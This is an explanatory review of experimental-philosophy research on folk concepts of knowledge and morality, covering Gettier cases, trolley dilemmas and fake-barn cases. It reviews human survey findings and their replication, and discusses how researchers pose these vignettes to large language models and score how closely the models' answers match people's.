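# Experimental-philosophy tests of large language models' folk concepts of knowledge and morality

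## Thought-experiment cases, folk concepts and how they are put to a language model

Experimental philosophers bring data to philosophical questions, most often by asking ordinary people to judge short invented stories involving concepts such as knowledge, intention and moral wrongness. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, date the field in its present form to roughly the early 2000s. About twenty years later, researchers began giving the same stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn from enormous amounts of human writing to predict what text comes next. The researchers want to know whether a system trained on so much human writing about knowledge and morality has learned the concepts as well as the words.

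The stories are mostly older than the models, and they began as weapons in arguments between philosophers.

### The method of cases

An account of a concept implies a verdict about every possible situation, including odd ones, and the method of cases tests the account by comparing those verdicts with our judgments. Suppose the account is that an act is right if and only if it produces the most well-being. A stock counterexample, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012), concerns a transplant surgeon with five dying patients, each in need of a different organ, and one healthy person in for a check-up. Secretly cutting up the healthy person would kill one person and save five, so the account implies that the surgeon ought to do it. That seems plainly wrong, so we must reject either the judgment or the account, and a critic of the account will reject the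 account.

How much such a judgment proves depends on how the philosopher uses it. Maynes (2021), in *The Method(s) of Cases*, distinguishes several uses that look similar in writing. A philosopher may treat people's response as evidence that the response is true, arguing that the surgeon may not operate because people think so and are reliable about such matters. Or the philosopher may draw a conclusion only about what a word means. A response can also be evidence about the respondent. If someone thinks it wrong to push a man off a footbridge, that tells us something about the person's psychology, whether or not pushing is wrong. Studies of language models mostly need only this more modest use, because they study the model itself.

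### Gettier's ten coins

The most famous use of the method is Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Gettier attacked a definition of knowledge that several philosophers had held in slightly different words. On that definition, a person knows a proposition exactly when it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the president was wrong, and Smith himself will get the job. He also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he doesn't know it.

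Now run the definition on the belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

1. The belief is true, because Smith is that man and Smith has ten coins.
2. Smith believes it.
3. Smith has justification for it. This step rests on two assumptions that Gettier sets out beforehand. One is that a person can have justification for a belief that happens to be false, as Smith does for the belief about Jones. The other is that justification survives deduction: whoever has it for one proposition, and correctly deduces another from it, has it for the other as well.
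4. Yet Smith does not know. The coins in Smith's pocket make the belief true, and Smith bases it on the coins in Jones's.

The three conditions can all hold without knowledge, so they are not sufficient for it. They might still be necessary, and Gettier does not argue otherwise. A defender of the definition can reject one of the assumptions, for example by requiring justification to guarantee truth. Smith's belief about Jones would then not count as justified, but neither would most of what people believe on good evidence. Or the defender can insist that Smith does know. Gettier thought it clear that Smith does not, but he did not survey other people's judgments.

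A Gettier case is a story in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. To construct one, a writer gives a character good evidence for something false, has the character infer a weaker claim from it, and makes the weaker claim true by chance. One of Gettier's own examples has this structure. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, picks a city at random, and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or their friend Brown is in Barcelona. Jones is driving a rental car and doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. This method is useful for testing language models because a researcher can write a new story with the same structure, and a story written after a model's training data ended cannot have been in that data.

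### Two trolleys

In ethics, the equivalent stock stories involve runaway vehicles. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other. Foot compared this with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both stories one death would save five people, yet it seems that the driver should steer towards the one man and that the judge must not frame anybody. The doctrine of the double effect would explain this by intention, since the judge intends a death as part of his plan and the driver only foresees one. Foot instead preferred to explain it by saying that the duty not to injure outweighs the duty to give aid. The driver will injure somebody whichever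 way he steers, whereas the judge would be injuring one person in order to aid others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged that explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander. In this case, now called the switch dilemma, the bystander sees the trolley heading for five workmen and can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. A bystander who does nothing injures nobody, so Foot's principle implies that the bystander should not throw the switch, but Thomson thought the bystander may do so. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Everyone Thomson had asked about this case said that pushing him would be impermissible.

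The pair holds the arithmetic fixed, and philosophers usually read it as isolating whether the agent uses the victim's death, or at least the victim's body, as a means. Thomson gives a neat test. Suppose the one person had vanished just before the agent acted. At the switch, the five would still survive. On the footbridge they would die, because nothing would stop the trolley. (Thomson doubted that this could be the whole story. If the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the one man's body keeps the trolley from reaching them, the bystander does need him, and yet turning the trolley still seemed permissible to her. Her own answer appeals to rights: shoving a man infringes a right of his, and turning a trolley, in itself, infringes nobody's.)

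The switch and footbridge cases are also a bit sloppy as a controlled comparison, because they differ in two features at once. On the footbridge, the agent uses the man as a means, and the force that hits him comes from the agent's own muscles, which *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) calls personal force. At the switch, the death is a side effect and there is no personal force. The study tested versions that separate the two features. In one, the agent drops the man through a trap door by remote switch, which uses him as a means without personal force. In another, the agent runs across a narrow bridge to reach a switch and knocks a man to his death on the way, which involves personal force but makes the death a side effect. People's disapproval depended on the two features in combination. So a respondent who says yes to the switch and no to the footbridge might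 be responding to the difference between means and side effects, to personal force or, in the case of a language model, to little more than the verb "push".

### From the armchair to the survey

Philosophers traditionally judged such stories themselves. Frank Jackson, who considers the analysis of ordinary concepts central to philosophy, accepted that what people find intuitive is an empirical matter, but thought that asking oneself or one's students would generally be enough. Sytsma and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Christopher Hill reported that informants dismissed as absurd the idea that an injured soldier who denies being in pain might still be in severe pain. But when Reuter and Sytsma gave 57 people a written story about soldiers who feel nothing until the battle is over, 70.2% chose the description in which a soldier has a pain during the battle but does not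 feel it.

A vignette is a story of this kind followed by a question about whether a concept applies. Plain surveys show how often people apply the concept. To find out what influences their judgments, experimenters write several versions of a vignette, called conditions, which vary some feature and hold the rest fixed, and randomly assign people to them. In the standard example, Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiment, a company chairman approves a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also affect the environment but not caring how. The programme harms the environment in one condition and helps it in the other. Of the people who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% of those who read about help said that he helped it intentionally. This asymmetry is called the Knobe effect. Researchers call the size of such a shift its effect size,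 and often measure it relative to how much answers vary within a condition.

### Matching people, having the concept, being a knower

A folk concept is a concept as ordinary speakers use it, and their judgments about cases show how they use it. Concept grasp is the ability to apply a concept correctly to both familiar and new cases, responding only to the features that matter.

It is hard to check whether a verdict on a thought experiment is correct. As Maynes notes, a meteorologist's forecasts can be checked against the weather, but nobody has independent access to the facts about knowledge or wrongness. For a folk concept, the natural yardstick is what competent speakers say, but people may misapply their own concepts. For example, some philosophers take the Knobe effect to show that the concept of intentional action has a moral component, while others think that people are making a mistake.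 It is also not settled which features of a case matter. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, concedes that personal force and the means/side-effect distinction together do not account for the whole pattern of trolley judgments.

With that in hand, three questions come apart that discussions of AI tend to run together.

Do a model's answers match people's? This is a matter of comparing two sets of responses.

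A language model could match people's answers without having the concept being tested. A lookup table that stored every published vignette with its majority answer would match people perfectly on those vignettes without understanding anything. Memorisation, meaning the reproduction of answers or patterns tied to texts seen in training, is a more realistic version of the same problem.

Testing whether a model grasps the concepts of knowledge and morality doesn't settle whether the model itself knows things or is moral. A good con artist understands "morally wrong" very well, and can foresee exactly which acts will outrage people, without being a better person for it. Likewise, a model could sort stories about knowledge flawlessly, and it would still be an open question whether it knows anything.

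Vignette experiments directly measure how closely a model's answers match people's. If the stories are new and carefully varied, the experiments also give evidence about whether the model grasps the concept being tested. They provide almost no evidence about whether models are knowers or moral agents, and researchers can run them without taking a side on that question. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) use words like "intuitions" for what models produce but explicitly stay neutral on whether models have mental states.

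### Putting a vignette to a model

The same study is a good guide to procedure, although its models (GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b) all date from 2023. A model receives a text prompt and continues it. Almeida and colleagues began with a system message, a standing instruction on how to reply. For questions on a numerical scale, they used it to tell the model to return only a number within the range and not to explain its reasoning. They then presented the vignette and its questions in the wording that the human participants had seen. For the chairman story, each model first rated blame or praise from 0 to 6 and then answered yes or no on whether the chairman acted intentionally.

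They repeated this 100 times per model for most of the experiments, clearing the conversation before each new run, and treated each run as if it were one participant. The runs differ because the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software pick less likely tokens more often.

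Repeated runs of a model are only loosely comparable to a group of human participants. A hundred people differ in upbringing, language and mood, whereas a hundred runs all sample one system, and adding runs only gives a more precise estimate of how that system behaves at a given temperature setting. The experimenter also chooses that setting. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from its default of 1 to 1.2 because the default produced so little variety. They used 0.95 for Gemini Pro and 0.85 for the other two models, on scales that differ between companies. A model's response variance, the amount by which its answers to one question differ, therefore depends partly on the set-up. It can still be strikingly low. Park and colleagues, working with an earlier OpenAI model, coined the term "correct answer" effect for cases where a model gives the same answer on nearly every run to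 a question that divides people.

Models sometimes fail to give usable answers. In an experiment about deception, Claude 2.1 wrote long-form text instead of picking an option in 73% of its answers, and Llama 2 did so every time, so the researchers dropped both models from that comparison. Forbidding explanations also has a drawback, since it elicits something like a snap judgment. Many current models can reason at length before they reply, so experimenters must also decide whether to let them.

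It also matters whether the experimenter tests a base model or a fine-tuned one. A base model has learned only to predict text. A researcher can compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word instead of running the same question repeatedly. Fine-tuning turns a base model into an assistant through further training, for instance to follow instructions or to give answers that human raters approve of. Almeida and colleagues tested only assistants and had no access to their token probabilities. They expected training on human approval to make models more humanlike, if anything. But a developer may want a model to have moral standards that differ from the average person's. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its Claude models to have, rules out even the white lies that many people think harmless. That rule covers Claude's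 own assertions, not its judgments of characters in stories. Still, when a fine-tuned model departs from human judgments, the cause may be a gap in what it learned from text or a preference added during fine-tuning.

### Why this bears on AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want or ought to want. There is no agreed definition of moral rightness or knowledge to program into them, and the history of the method of cases is largely a history of definitions failing. But people use these concepts without defining them, so a concept that a model learns from human text, as a child learns one from talk, is a candidate substitute for a definition. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues pursued this idea early on with a benchmark that tests whether models can predict widespread moral judgments about described scenarios.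 They suggested that this ability might help to steer chatbots. Anthropic now relies on something similar. It expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, and says it cares less about Claude's ethical theorising than about its ethical practice.

Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity*, an undated entry in an online reference work, gives one reason to doubt that the substitute is good enough. Suppose that eighteen things matter to whether an act is right, but only seventeen of them vary in the examples a system learns from. The system can then fit every example and still have the wrong concept, and the error will appear only in an unusual situation where the eighteenth changes. A commenter on the entry found its arguments weak, partly because an agent can hold incomplete and tentative views about what is right, with firm ones about things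 like violating people's autonomy, and need not maximise some vague formula. Almeida and colleagues are concerned instead that, if AI systems could come to judge better than people do, tying them to ordinary moral judgment would limit them to human standards.

Researchers can at least test the worry about the eighteenth feature by writing two stories that differ only in that feature and checking whether the model's answer changes.

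## How people judge Gettier cases and trolley dilemmas

People often disagree about Gettier cases, so a language model's answer is not wrong just because it differs from a person's. Depending on the story and the question, anywhere from none to more than 80% of ordinary participants say that the character knows. Trolley dilemmas divide people too. Some of this variation is noise, but much of it follows features of the stories, and a model with the folk concept should vary its answers with those features.

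### A cultural difference that faded

Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published the first survey on a Gettier case in 2001. Undergraduates at Rutgers University read that Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. Bob doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to choose whether Bob really knows that Jill's car is American or only believes it. Among students with a Western background, 74% said he only believes it, compared with 43% of East Asian students and 39% of South Asian students.

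This was awkward for philosophers, who had assumed that everyone shared their verdict. But Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, pointed out that the two Asian groups had only 23 members each, and later researchers could not replicate the difference. Nagel, San Juan and Mar (2013), in *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs*, gave Canadian undergraduates the Buick story word for word, though with different answer options. Overall, 59% denied that Bob knows. Among white students, 32% firmly said that he does know, compared with 29% of East Asians and 43% of South Asians, and the ethnic groups did not differ significantly. Some of the minority students probably came from families long settled in Canada, which would shrink any cultural gap. Turri (2014), in *Knowledge Judgments in “Gettier” Cases*, mentions another failed replication, by Kim and Yuan,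 who used the original materials with American undergraduates.

Students answering in English can't tell us much about how "know" works in other languages, so Machery and colleagues surveyed people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States in Portuguese, Bengali, Japanese and English. A larger team then ran one Gettier case at 24 sites in 17 languages, as Machery, Stich and colleagues describe in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*. In that case, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, has not come home from work. He phones a hospital and hears that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, so he rushes out to drive there. The patient is another woman with the same name, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital a few miles away.

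After excluding people who misread the story or thought Paul's belief unjustified, the team analysed answers from 2,230 people. At 23 of the 24 sites, between about 70% and 90% chose the description saying that Paul thought he knew his wife was in hospital but did not actually know it. These sites included a community of the Nasa people in Colombia, where three quarters chose it. The exception was a sample of 21 Bedouins in Israel, which is too small to support a firm conclusion.

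The cultural difference reported originally probably doesn't exist, at least for some Gettier cases, but this doesn't show that everyone has the same concept of knowledge. As the four-country study noted, every language might have a concept that requires more than justified true belief, but the additional requirements might differ between languages.

### "Knew" or "thought he knew"

The 70–90% figure depends heavily on which question is asked. The same participants had first answered a plainer question about whether Paul knew or did not know that his wife was in hospital. At about half the sites, their answers to it did not differ significantly from an even split. In France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran, and among the Bedouins, most people said that Paul knew.

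One explanation is that people sometimes use "know" to mean feeling certain. A fan may say "I knew we were going to win, and then we lost" without sounding contradictory to her listeners. Participants who say that Paul knew may mean only that he was sure, and an answer containing "thought he knew" lets them say so. The effect is strong among Bengali speakers. Machery, Stich and colleagues (2018) report in *Gettier Was Framed!* that only 36.2% of Indian participants denied knowledge in the hospital story when asked the plain question, but 88.4% did when asked the contrasting one. The researchers suspect that the usual Bengali translation of "know", *jáná*, also covers some of what English speakers call believing.

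The longer question might also make people more likely to deny that the character knows. Nagel and colleagues asked it only as a follow-up, to participants who had already said that the character knew. Their 208 students read several kinds of story, and the scored answers were as follows.

| Kind of story | Denied knowledge at once | Denied it on the follow-up | Attributed knowledge both times |
|---|---|---|---|
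| Ordinary true belief | 14.4% | 10.3% | 75.3% |
| True belief, with a possible error mentioned | 33.0% | 25.6% | 41.5% |
| Gettier case | 41.1% | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Justified false belief | 67.8% | 18.0% | 14.3% |

In their first answers, 59% of participants attributed knowledge in the Gettier cases. The "lay denial" in the paper's title rests on a follow-up question put only to those participants. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, who had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier, rightly objected that attribution can only fall if only people who say yes get a chance to change their minds. Machery and colleagues accepted the criticism and put both questions to everyone. Still, the follow-up changed far more answers about Gettier cases than about ordinary true beliefs, so it did not simply lower attribution across the board.

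The table also shows that not all participants attributed knowledge in the ordinary-knowledge stories, and that about one in seven firmly attributed knowledge of something false, whether through inattention or a loose use of "know". A model that answers the control stories perfectly is therefore unlike a human sample.

Merely mentioning a possible error made people less willing to attribute knowledge, by nearly as much as an actual Gettier case did. In one such story, a woman reads the time from a working clock, but participants are told that clocks sometimes break and that she has not checked this one. Her belief is not true by the kind of luck found in Gettier cases. A model that denies knowledge in a Gettier case may likewise be reacting to the mention of fakes and faults, and an experimenter needs a control story with the same mentions to find out.

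### Some Gettier cases look like knowledge

Starmans and Friedman's 2012 experiments challenged the assumption that laypeople share Gettier's verdict. In one story, Katie leaves her pen on the coffee table and takes a shower. Two burglars slip in. One takes the pen, and the other absentmindedly leaves his own identical pen in its place. Katie still believes there is a pen on the table, and she is right, but only by luck. In this case, 69% of participants chose "really knows" over "only thinks". Only two of the seven stories in their experiments drew the verdict philosophers would expect.

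They explained the difference by the kind of evidence the character starts with. Authentic evidence, roughly, makes the belief true when the character forms it, whereas apparent evidence only looks informative. Turri illustrates this with their story of Corey, who reads the date 1936 on a quarter and drops it into his piggy bank. The coin really is from 1936 in the authentic version, but in the apparent version it is from 1938 and part of the date has rubbed off. In both versions, Corey's roommate removes the coin while Corey naps, and another 1936 quarter, which Corey knows nothing about, lies deep in the bank. Corey wakes up believing that the bank contains a 1936 coin. Participants tended to say that he knows this in the authentic version and that he doesn't in the apparent one.

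Starmans and Friedman concluded that laypeople understand knowledge as justified true belief that began with authentic evidence, which is close to the old definition. On this view, laypeople would agree with Gettier about the ten coins, since Smith starts from a false assurance, but disagree with philosophers about Katie's pen. Nagel and colleagues dispute the general claim because they found majorities against knowledge in Gettier cases once they counted answers to the follow-up question. Their participants were still readier to attribute knowledge initially when the evidence was authentic, by a reported factor of 2.28, so the distinction does seem to affect people's judgments, whichever theory is right.

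In a finer-grained experiment, Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw found that people judge some Gettier cases very differently from others. Emma buys a stone from a diamond display, pockets it and leaves the shop, believing that she has a diamond in her pocket. When the stone was real and a thief tried but failed to steal it, more than 80% of participants said she knew she had one, about as many as when there was no thief. When the stone was fake and the thief took it, but Emma's grandmother had long ago sewn a real diamond into that pocket, fewer than 20% said she knew, about as few as when she just had a fake. The proportion fell in between when the thief stole a real diamond and someone slipped another into the pocket, or when the replacement resembled what Emma had in mind.

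Turri concludes that "Gettier case" is a useless category, because knowing that a story belongs to it doesn't help predict how people will judge it. This is useful for testing models, because experimenters can compare a model's judgments with people's across a graded series of stories rather than against a single verdict. The stories vary in whether the character perceived the thing that made the belief true, whether that thing stayed in place, and how closely its replacement resembled it.

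### Barns, houses and other fakes

The failed theft has the same structure as a puzzle Alvin Goldman introduced in 1976. A man driving through the country sees a barn and believes it is a barn. He is right, but he doesn't realise that the district is full of barn façades and that he happens to be looking at the only real one. Many philosophers say he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake.

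Laypeople mostly disagree with philosophers who deny knowledge in fake-barn cases. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues surveyed people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York, using a version with houses instead of barns. After a tornado wrecks a farming area, the locals put up house façades for tourists. Gerald points out a cow to his son, and then a house, which happens to be real. On a scale from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"), the 169 people who passed the comprehension questions gave average ratings above 5 for the cow. For the house, the average was 4.11 if Gerald had not yet encountered any façades and 4.51 if he had already passed many, so the façades lowered the ratings a little but left them well above the midpoint. Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021), in *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*,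 gave the story to online participants without philosophy degrees, and 65.8% said that Gerald knows. Participants who also saw a drawing of the scene were more likely to understand the story but attributed knowledge about as often as the rest, so confusion about the set-up does not explain why laypeople disagree with philosophers here.

Fakes do make some difference to whether people attribute knowledge. Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw found no significant difference between 98 participants' answers to a story about a man who spots the one real animal among lookalikes of another species and a version with no lookalikes, but their experiment was probably too small to detect the effect. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the comparison with 4,724 people across 19 regions. They added a fake-barn story and a story about fake diamonds, and replaced the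 choice between "knows" and "only believes" with a sliding scale. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary stories than in the ones with fakes. The original animal story produced the smallest effect, similar in size to the one in the first experiment. FORRT's *Knowledge and luck*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. That seems right, because fakes make people less likely to attribute knowledge, but most people can still attribute it, as in the story of Gerald's house.

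### Order, staging and stopped clocks

Machery and colleagues compared the hospital story with another well-known Gettier case. Wanda glances at a station clock that reads 4:15 and concludes that this is the time. She is right, but only by coincidence, because the clock stopped two days ago. Among 298 Americans, 76.4% denied knowledge in the hospital story on the plain question, and only 35.3% did in the clock story. With the "feels like she knows" wording, the gap narrowed because denials rose to 85.1% for the hospital story and 63.3% for the clock.

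The researchers treat the difference between the stories as philosophically irrelevant, since both characters arrive at a true belief from misleading evidence. If they are right, people's answers are also a problem for Starmans and Friedman, because a stopped clock seems a clear case of apparent evidence. Yet most people said on the plain question that Wanda knows the time. Perhaps people trust their eyes more than a voice on the telephone, or notice Paul's false belief about which hospital his wife is in more readily than Wanda's false belief about the clock.

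The order of the stories also mattered, though less. Half of the participants read about a woman who mistakes a fake diamond for a real one before they read the Gettier case. On the plain question, this lowered denials of knowledge in the Gettier case from 61.5% to 49.7%. A story about an ordinary piece of knowledge had no such effect in a further experiment. The researchers suggest that reading about a plainly false belief makes people attend to whether a belief is true, as Wanda's is. Clearing a model's conversation before each question, as Almeida and colleagues did, keeps order effects out of the model's answers, but the human figures used for comparison may still contain them.

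Breaking a story into stages has a larger effect. In *A conspicuous art* (2013), Turri proposed that laypeople fail to notice how a Gettier case works unless someone walks them through it. On the first screen of his version, Robert displays a rare silver dollar in his library and tells his dinner guests that there is one there. On the second, a thief has already taken it. On the third, we learn that two centuries ago a carpenter dropped an identical coin into the mortar of the library fireplace, where it still lies. After each screen, participants said whether the library contained such a coin. At the end, 89% said that Robert "only thinks he knows" there is one. When the second screen was changed so that the coin had fallen onto the rug instead of being stolen, 84% chose "really knows". Replacing "only thinks he knows" with "only believes" made no significant difference.

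The procedure gave similar results with a story about a painted mule and a hidden zebra, where all 24 participants denied knowledge, and with 27 people in India, 15% of whom attributed knowledge. The Indian figure rises to 33% if the 54 other participants who failed the comprehension questions are included. The most careful test used a single story about Grace, whose pen rolls off the table when passing construction traffic shakes the flat, while a long-lost pen falls out of the light fitting and lands in its place. 48% of people said Grace knew there was a pen on the table when they saw the whole story at once, compared with 29% when they saw it in stages. The difference was not statistically significant on this measure, but it was on one that also took account of people's confidence.

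Turri concludes that staging helps people judge competently, but it may also steer them. To pass the comprehension check on Robert's second screen, participants had to answer that there was no coin in the library, so they had just committed themselves to his being wrong. Those who read about the coin on the rug never had to make that commitment.

### Where laypeople and philosophers part

Most published philosophers hold that the protagonist of a Gettier case lacks knowledge. Laypeople often agree, and when they do, we cannot tell from a model's answer which group's judgments it follows. The following results, all from people who read the whole story at once, show which stories the two groups judge differently.

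| Story | Answer options | Laypeople who attributed knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Wife in another hospital | Knows / doesn't know | 24% (Machery and colleagues) |
| Stopped clock | Knows / doesn't know | 65% (Machery and colleagues) |
| Stopped clock | Knows / feels like she knows but doesn't | 37% (Machery and colleagues) |
| Burglars' pen | Really knows / only thinks | 69% (Starmans and Friedman) |
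| Burglars' pen, rerun | Really knows / only thinks | 57% (Turri) |
| One real house among façades | Knows / doesn't know | 66% (Bergenholtz and colleagues) |

The pen case, the façade case and the clock case with the plain question are therefore the useful ones, because most people's answers to them differ from those in the epistemology literature. If a model answers "she doesn't know" in all three, it matches that literature, which was very likely in its training data, and disagrees with most of the public.

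Philosophers are not quite as united as this suggests. Turri complained in 2014 that nobody had published a survey of their opinions. He argued that published agreement might partly be an artefact, because editors and referees who share the verdict may turn away dissenters, and students who don't share it may study something else. But Starmans and Friedman had by then compared philosophers with academics in other disciplines and found striking differences in how they judged Gettier cases, as Machery and colleagues report.

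It is unclear whether philosophers notice something that others miss or have just learned to give the answers their field expects. One result from the 24-site survey supports expertise. Machery and colleagues gave participants three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The odds of denying that Paul knew were two to three times as high among people who solved all three as among people who solved none. A result from the Canadian study counts against expertise. Students who had taken a philosophy course did not answer significantly differently from the rest, though most of them had taken only one.

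### The switch and the footbridge around the world

Trolley dilemmas have been tested on much larger samples. In *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) surveyed volunteers who visited the Moral Machine website. On average across countries, 81% accepted diverting the trolley with a switch, 72% accepted diverting it onto a loop where one man's body would stop it, and 51% accepted pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. People in every country ranked the three in that order. Acceptance varied considerably between countries and was lower where people have less freedom to choose and replace their friends and associates. Because the volunteers weren't representative samples of their countries, the ranking is better evidence than any single national percentage.

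Thomson reported that everyone she asked thought pushing the man off the footbridge was impermissible, but only about half of the respondents in this sample thought so. A model whose answer is always "impermissible" would match everyone Thomson asked but only about half of these respondents.

In *Situational Factors Shape Moral Judgements in the Trolley Dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene and colleagues' experiments on personal force with 27,502 people in 45 countries. People in Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries all found a sacrifice less acceptable when the agent had to use the force of their own muscles. In Western countries, the study also replicated the American finding that personal force matters especially when the agent uses the victim as a means. The evidence elsewhere was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

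The order in which people read trolley dilemmas also affects their judgments. Machery and colleagues cite an experiment by Lanteri and others in which 94% of participants accepted pulling the switch when they read the switch dilemma before the footbridge dilemma, and 78% when they read it afterwards. In another experiment, by Liao and others, people were more willing to accept redirecting the trolley in the loop dilemma if they had just read the switch dilemma than if they had just read the footbridge dilemma.

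### How well the findings hold up

*Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova, Strickland and colleagues, 2018) is the broadest check on the field. Twenty research teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015, and about 70% replicated. That rate is good compared with psychology's, where a large replication project in 2015 again found statistically significant results in only 36% of the studies it repeated.

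Among the findings about knowledge, differences between groups of people have replicated least well. The cultural difference in the Buick case did not replicate. Colaço and colleagues found that participants over 30 were less willing than younger ones to say that Gerald knows he saw a house, but Bergenholtz and colleagues could not reproduce this age difference. They found instead that women attributed knowledge more often than men (72.2% against 59.8%), whereas the 24-site survey had found no gender difference in the case about Paul's wife.

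Differences between stories have replicated much more reliably than exact percentages. The gap between the hospital and clock stories appeared again in a second American sample, and experiments by different teams still find that people distinguish authentic from apparent evidence. But in the story of the burglars' pen, 69% of participants first said that Katie really knows, and only 57% did when Turri reran it. The figure was 65% when he specified in the question the moment she finishes her shower, and 41% when he no longer described the second pen as identical. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so chance alone could account for much of that spread. A researcher who scores a model against the 69% alone is relying on one small sample.

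## How agreement between models and people is scored

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers mainly tested whether models match human judgments. Researchers measure this match in several ways, and the same answers can score almost perfectly on one measure and terribly on another.

### A worked example

Suppose people and a model rate how wrong an act is, on a scale from 1 to 7, in an experiment with four conditions. People average 2, 3, 5 and 6, with a pooled standard deviation of 1.5 (roughly, how far a typical answer lies from its condition's average). The model averages 1, 2, 6 and 7, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.4. The model's answers vary only in the two middle conditions, since it can average exactly 1 or 7 only by giving that answer on every run.

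| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Verdict, counting an average above 4 as "wrong" | Same in all four conditions |
| Correlation of the condition means | 0.99 |
| Error in each condition mean | 1 point |
| Difference between the extreme conditions | 4 points for people, 6 for the model |
| The same difference in standard deviations | 2.7 for people, 15 for the model |

The correlation is based on how far each mean is from the overall average, which is 4 for both people and the model. These deviations are −2, −1, 1 and 2 for people and −3, −2, 2 and 3 for the model. The products of the paired deviations add up to 16. The squared deviations add up to 10 for people and 26 for the model, so the correlation is 16/√(10 × 26), or about 0.99.

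A researcher could truthfully report either that this model agrees with people on every verdict or that its effect is more than five times too large.

### What each measure can hide

The simplest score is the share of cases in which a model gives the same answer as the majority of human judges. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had three people judge each of 500 short moral cases from the benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority 88–89% of the time. A smaller model, Gemma 12B, matched it 78.5% of the time overall, but only 50.5% of the time on questions about which of two outcomes is better, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

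This score also treats a 51% majority like a 99% one. In the 42-country trolley survey, an average of 51% accepted pushing the man off the footbridge. A model that always accepts it would count as agreeing with people and one that never does would not, though both are about equally far from how people's answers split. Lopsided sets of cases can also inflate the score. If most people say "wrong" in nine cases out of ten, a model that says "wrong" every time scores 90%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would give that model zero.

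Correlation depends on the pattern of the means, so shifting or stretching them all makes no difference. In the worked example, a model that averaged 3.8, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.2 would have a correlation of exactly 1 with people, although it would barely distinguish the conditions. With only four means, the correlation can be high even when the model misses an important contrast. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is overbilling an insurer. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In one of their two comparisons, the models' average ratings of the doctor's character correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. Yet Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.92, rated the silent doctor and the one who went to the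 newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08 on a six-point scale). For every model, the typical error across all the ratings was 1.1 to 1.4 points.

Researchers can instead test whether changing a feature shifts the model's answers in the same direction as people's, and whether the shift is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would usually produce. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran 156 psychology and management experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Depending on the model, 73–81% of the significant main effects found in people were reproduced as significant effects in the same direction. But where the human study had found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68–83% of cases. Some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Even so, a model that reacts to nearly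 every change will reproduce most real effects, and researchers can't use its answers to identify which features matter to people.

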